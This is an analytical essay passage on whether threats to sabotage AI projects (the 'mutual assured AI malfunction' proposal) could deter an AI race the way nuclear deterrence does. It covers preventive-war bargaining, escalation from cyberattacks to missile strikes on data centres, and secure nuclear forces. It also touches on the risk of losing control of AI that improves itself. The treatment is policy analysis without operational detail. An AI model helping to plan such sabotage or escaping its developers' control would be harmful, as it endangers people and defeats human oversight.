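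A better test would give teams of experienced officials the same crisis, with AI advice for half of them. Some teams would have an hour to decide and others ten minutes. The opponent would have submarines that could retaliate after any attack, so a first strike would not win the game. Researchers could see whether AI advice makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, whether time pressure makes them check the advice less, and whether a secure second-strike force gives them the confidence to wait.

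## Whether threats to sabotage AI projects could work like mutually assured destruction

A secure second-strike force gives leaders confidence to wait only if they expect it to stay secure. A government that expects a rival's AI to make its nuclear deterrent ineffective within three years has a reason to launch a preventive attack now, even if it is safe today and nobody is threatening it.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

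In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight when some settlement would usually suit both sides better. One of his answers was that a country growing stronger can't commit to honouring a settlement later, when it will be able to demand more. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later showed that this problem can cause war when power shifts far and fast enough.

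Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 100, of which 20 comes this year and 80 in later years. Each would lose 20 in a war, and the winner would take everything. If they are equally strong today, fighting is worth 30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both would prefer to split the 100 evenly. But suppose one side's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent next year. It would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so its rival could take the whole 80. The rival can offer at most the 20 that comes this year, which is less than the 30 the declining side expects from fighting now, so the declining side attacks.

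If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, fighting next year would still be worth 12 (0.4 × 80 − 20), so the rival would have to leave it at least that much. With the 20 this year, peace could bring it 32, and a bargain would again be possible.

Each side would lose far more than 20 in a full-scale war between nuclear powers, so the declining side would do better to accept almost any settlement. It might instead look for an attack that stops the shift in power with smaller losses to itself.

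### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence based on threats to sabotage AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect a great power to sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival sole control of such a system. If every power expects this, none should try to gain sole control. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

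The threat would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to missile strikes on data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. It might also lose control of what it had built, which would alarm even its allies.

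Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and they recommend that governments make these threats more orderly. Governments would explain which steps they might take and when, discuss the limits, and let rivals check what their data centres are doing. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as preparation to seize power.

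### The argument in three premises

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reduces the prediction to three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar.
2. China will then sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
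3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads in AI, but the countries could swap roles. He thinks Russia might have more reason to attack than China, because Russia can't compete in AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also names Vladimir Putin as a possible saboteur.

Delaney supports the first premise by citing China's skill at spying on American companies and the chance that AI will speed up its own development. He also notes a point against it, which is that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. He gives the premise a 70 per cent chance of being true.

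The second premise involves the commitment problem that Fearon described. The United States could promise not to overthrow China's government, and could even train its AI to refuse to help with an overthrow and to block any replacement AI that lacks the same rule. But Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, or that China would trust it to keep the promise. China may, however, fear retaliation or expect to catch up by copying American advances. Delaney puts the probability of this premise at 60 per cent.

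He also gives the third a 60 per cent chance, because Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to slow its own projects in return. But hawkish officials might still refuse to look weak. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent. The other outcomes in the table are calculated from the same figures.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
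| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't carry out effective sabotage | 28% |
| China sabotages American AI, and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |
| China sabotages American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |

In one analyst's judgement, the United States has a 40 per cent chance of refusing to back down once effective sabotage starts, a risk that is not visible in the headline figure. Refusal need not mean war, because the United States might only move its AI work to protected sites. But it would leave two nuclear powers in an open conflict that neither knew how to end.

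### How sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to stop an AI project before it is finished, even though the project may be hidden. The table compares the two threats on the five properties that matter most for deterrence.

| Property | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Cities and their people | A project, and perhaps months or years of progress |
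| Certainty | High while enough weapons can survive | Doubtful, and likely to change as security improves |
| Visibility of the threat | Rivals can see silos and missile tests | Rivals can guess the methods, but the details must stay secret |
| Time to decide | Days or longer, if the forces are secure | Perhaps months, with a deadline nobody can see |
| Chance of stopping or undoing it | None after launch | Often good for a cyberattack, poor for a missile strike |

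Sabotaging an AI project would destroy less than a nuclear attack, so the threat works differently. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. It might therefore go ahead and hope for the best. In Waltz's terms, MAIM relies more on defence, or denial, than on punishment.

Suppose a country's AI project costs 10 and would bring in 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, the expected gain is still 10 (0.2 × 100 − 10), so the country goes ahead. Sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time before the country should expect a loss. A threat to destroy cities can deter the country even if it is much less likely to be carried out. If the project also carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation that would do 1,000 in damage, its expected value would fall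 from a gain of 10 to a loss of 40.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country. Protecting a project against sabotage would take money from research, and a country that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Rivals could then consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable answer, but it reintroduces punishment and the risk of war that limited sabotage was meant to avoid.

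A forum critique, *The Jackpot Jinx (or why "Superintelligence Strategy" is wrong)*, goes further and claims that MAIM produces no Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. That is too strong, because if sabotage worked 95 per cent of the time in the example, a country would lose 5 on average by racing, and both could do best by holding back. But this assumes that neither sabotages a rival that is holding back. If sabotage takes few resources and is hard to trace, each might do it anyway to get ahead, and restraint would then break down.

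Hendrycks and Khoja think comparing MAIM with MAD's assumptions is mostly unhelpful. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it can hold for some years until governments build something more stable. Strategists would usually call those efforts preventive rather than pre-emptive. The efforts were also aimed at a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither the United States nor China could assume about the other.

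### Whether anyone could see the line

AI development may have no moment as obvious as a nuclear explosion. Delaney points out that a leading country could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over. Even a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, might arrive gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI engineers. If AI did 30 per cent of a company's research one year, 60 per cent the next and 90 per cent the year after, rivals would have to decide which figure justified an attack.

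Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But another country loses little by leaving the grid alone. An AI company moves closer to a limit on AI whenever it improves its products, so staying well back would mean giving up income and military advantages. Governments would be more tempted to test a vague limit on AI than one on attacking power grids.

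A rival would also have to discover the recursion in time, because late sabotage may achieve nothing, whereas nuclear retaliation can come a day late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Even months could be too few. Suppose a recursion takes nine months to produce superintelligence, and a rival needs four months to discover it, two to confirm it and two to prepare the sabotage. The rival has one month to spare, but if the recursion takes six months, the sabotage comes two months late.

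Spying would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But a government couldn't tell from stolen files what a system will be able to do next year. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of it are often wrong. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, according to Delaney, so they could monitor a project that was heading there and fail to recognize it.

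Governments could reduce the uncertainty by tracking where AI chips are and letting AI-assisted inspectors into data centres. Delaney also suggests that people who favour MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into AI projects and sabotage them without missiles. Weaker security would also let rivals steal the models, which could also be stabilising, since a country that can copy the leading system has less need to destroy it.

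### How long sabotage would work

Leading AI projects are currently vulnerable to sabotage because they depend on a few fragile supply chains for chips and on large data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting all this would take so much time and effort that a country would fall behind. Delaney adds that China might only have to claim that it had planted hidden code in an American model to make the US armed forces afraid to use the model in a war.

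Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect AI projects to be exposed to sabotage only temporarily. Better algorithms and chips let developers train equally capable models with less equipment, and sabotaging one large site doesn't stop that progress. If training a system takes 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year, it would take about 1,200 after four years, which a government could hide far more easily. Developers are also learning to spread training over several sites.

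Cyberattacks may become less effective too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe damage to a chosen target with cyberattacks, including during wars. A leading AI project could also use its own systems to find and repair flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival would have only missiles left. It might then fire at a data centre in the mistaken belief that an advanced system was being trained there.

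A missile fired from China at a data centre in the United States would be extremely dangerous even if it carried a conventional warhead, because American officers could not be sure before it landed that the warhead wasn't nuclear. Sabotage is therefore most useful as a low-risk threat while AI projects are badly protected, since every improvement in their security pushes a worried rival towards riskier methods such as missile strikes.

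### Whether the victim would strike back

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project has to weigh what it would lose by waiting against the chance of starting a nuclear war. Suppose it rates the harm from a nuclear war at 5,000 and the harm from the rival's AI at only 40. Sabotage then makes sense only if the chance of nuclear war is below 0.8 per cent (40 ÷ 5,000). If the government instead expects to lose its independence, which it values at 1,000, it might accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. A government that believes superintelligence means subjugation could therefore take risks that its rival thinks no sane government would take.

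The victim's response would depend on the method of sabotage. A state might treat a damaged training run as one more cyberattack, but it could hardly ignore dead engineers or a burning data centre. Data centres used for AI may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so damage to them could look like the start of a wider attack.

Secrecy would make retaliation less likely but would also weaken the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless. They also say that early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an unexplained failure looks like a technical fault or a criminal attack. If the victim can't identify the saboteur, it doesn't know whose demands to meet. If it guesses wrong, it might retaliate against China for something Russia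 did.

### Prediction and policy

Some critics dispute MAIM's predictions about how states would behave. Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubted in an earlier article that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. With Abecassis, they also questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly widen a small lead, and that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks against it. This makes preparations likely, but it is weaker evidence that a leader would order an attack on a nuclear power's companies.

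Other critics object to recommending MAIM, whether or not the prediction is right. Rehman and colleagues call the threats "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion, and that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of mistaken attacks with or without MAIM.

The second reply works only if rivals would resort to sabotage anyway. On Delaney's figures, there is a 58 per cent chance that China either doesn't see the threat or doesn't carry out effective sabotage. He lists making China more worried about an American race as one measure for supporters of MAIM. If that raised the probability of each of the first two premises to 90 per cent and left the third unchanged, the chance that the United States would back down under sabotage would rise from 25 to 49 per cent.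 The chance of sabotage without an American retreat would also rise, from 17 to 32 per cent. The policy is easier to defend if governments first agree on what a mutual slowdown would look like, so that backing down is less humiliating.

Two RAND proposals would rely less on the threat of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. Resilience is closer to Wohlstetter's reasoning, because an attack that achieves little is less tempting. It also conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack. A rival that feared domination might see a more resilient American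 project as harder to stop and therefore more urgent to attack.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, has urged policymakers to put *Superintelligence Strategy* into action, but its campaign is not evidence that any government has done so. The Trump administration has sent mixed signals, calling its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* while loosening some limits on selling advanced chips to China. The US-China channel for AI incidents could help the two governments discuss limits, but neither a hotline nor a regular dialogue is a threat of sabotage. A government could also prepare for much of what MAIM describes without endorsing it, because its agencies already spy and plan cyberattacks routinely.

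### Whether an AI race endangers nuclear peace

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is against a country's own interests, partly because of the nuclear danger. Besides preventive war, they list familiar threats to MAD from autonomous weapons, better tracking of nuclear forces and poor military advice from AI. A race would leave less time to deal with each threat and make the rivals less willing to cooperate.

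Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

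On the new figures, however, racing is just as good as restraint if the other country holds back, and better if the other country races (1 instead of 0). If a country's choice had no effect on its rival's, it would still do best to race whenever it saw any chance of the rival racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's best argument is that its choice does have an effect. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of racing if a country holds back, and an 80 per cent chance if it races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average (0.8 × 3), while racing is worth 1.4 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). They don't want readers to put much weight on the exact payoffs, but the example shows why it matters whether a rival has already decided to race, and they doubt that China has.

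Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view in their October 2026 paper, but two of its three authors also wrote the earlier paper, so it isn't independent support. They describe three dangers of a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Because AI strength is hard to measure, two countries could each believe they would win a war. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

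They also give good reasons to doubt that a government would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not destroy a rival's programme, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

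Both papers show that a race could add to nuclear danger, but neither measures by how much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't tell whether a race or a system of sabotage threats would be more likely to cause nuclear escalation. They think deterrence might still be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead seemed close, because it could allow time for safety research and negotiation.

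### Why secure nuclear forces would weaken the motive

Fearon, whose theory explains preventive war, doubts that AI will give states enough reason to start one. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary, his essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country that fell far behind in AI could then still destroy its rival's cities.

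This changes the earlier bargaining example, in which the declining side attacked because its rival could later take the whole 80. If its nuclear weapons let it keep even 20 of that, peace could bring it up to 40, including the 20 from this year. That is more than the 30 it could expect from fighting, even before counting the damage from a nuclear war. The same security would also weaken MAIM. If the probability of Delaney's first premise fell from 70 to 20 per cent, the chance of sabotage followed by an American retreat would fall from 25 to 7 per cent, and the chance of sabotage without a retreat from 17 to 5 per cent. Threats to sabotage AI are therefore a poor backup for MAD, because states have the strongest reason to make them when they expect MAD to fail.

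An AI lead might also be too short or too small to matter. An article in Lawfare argues that weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread even faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate another, and a rival that can steal the leading models may never fall that far behind.

However, the reply based on nuclear security depends on what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of being disarmed could make a state quick to act in a crisis. They also doubt that people can reliably predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal. A leading country could calm some of these fears by limiting missile defences and staying away from its rival's submarines, which the rival could partly check. It would be much harder for the leading country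 to prove that its AI wasn't working on new ways to find those submarines.
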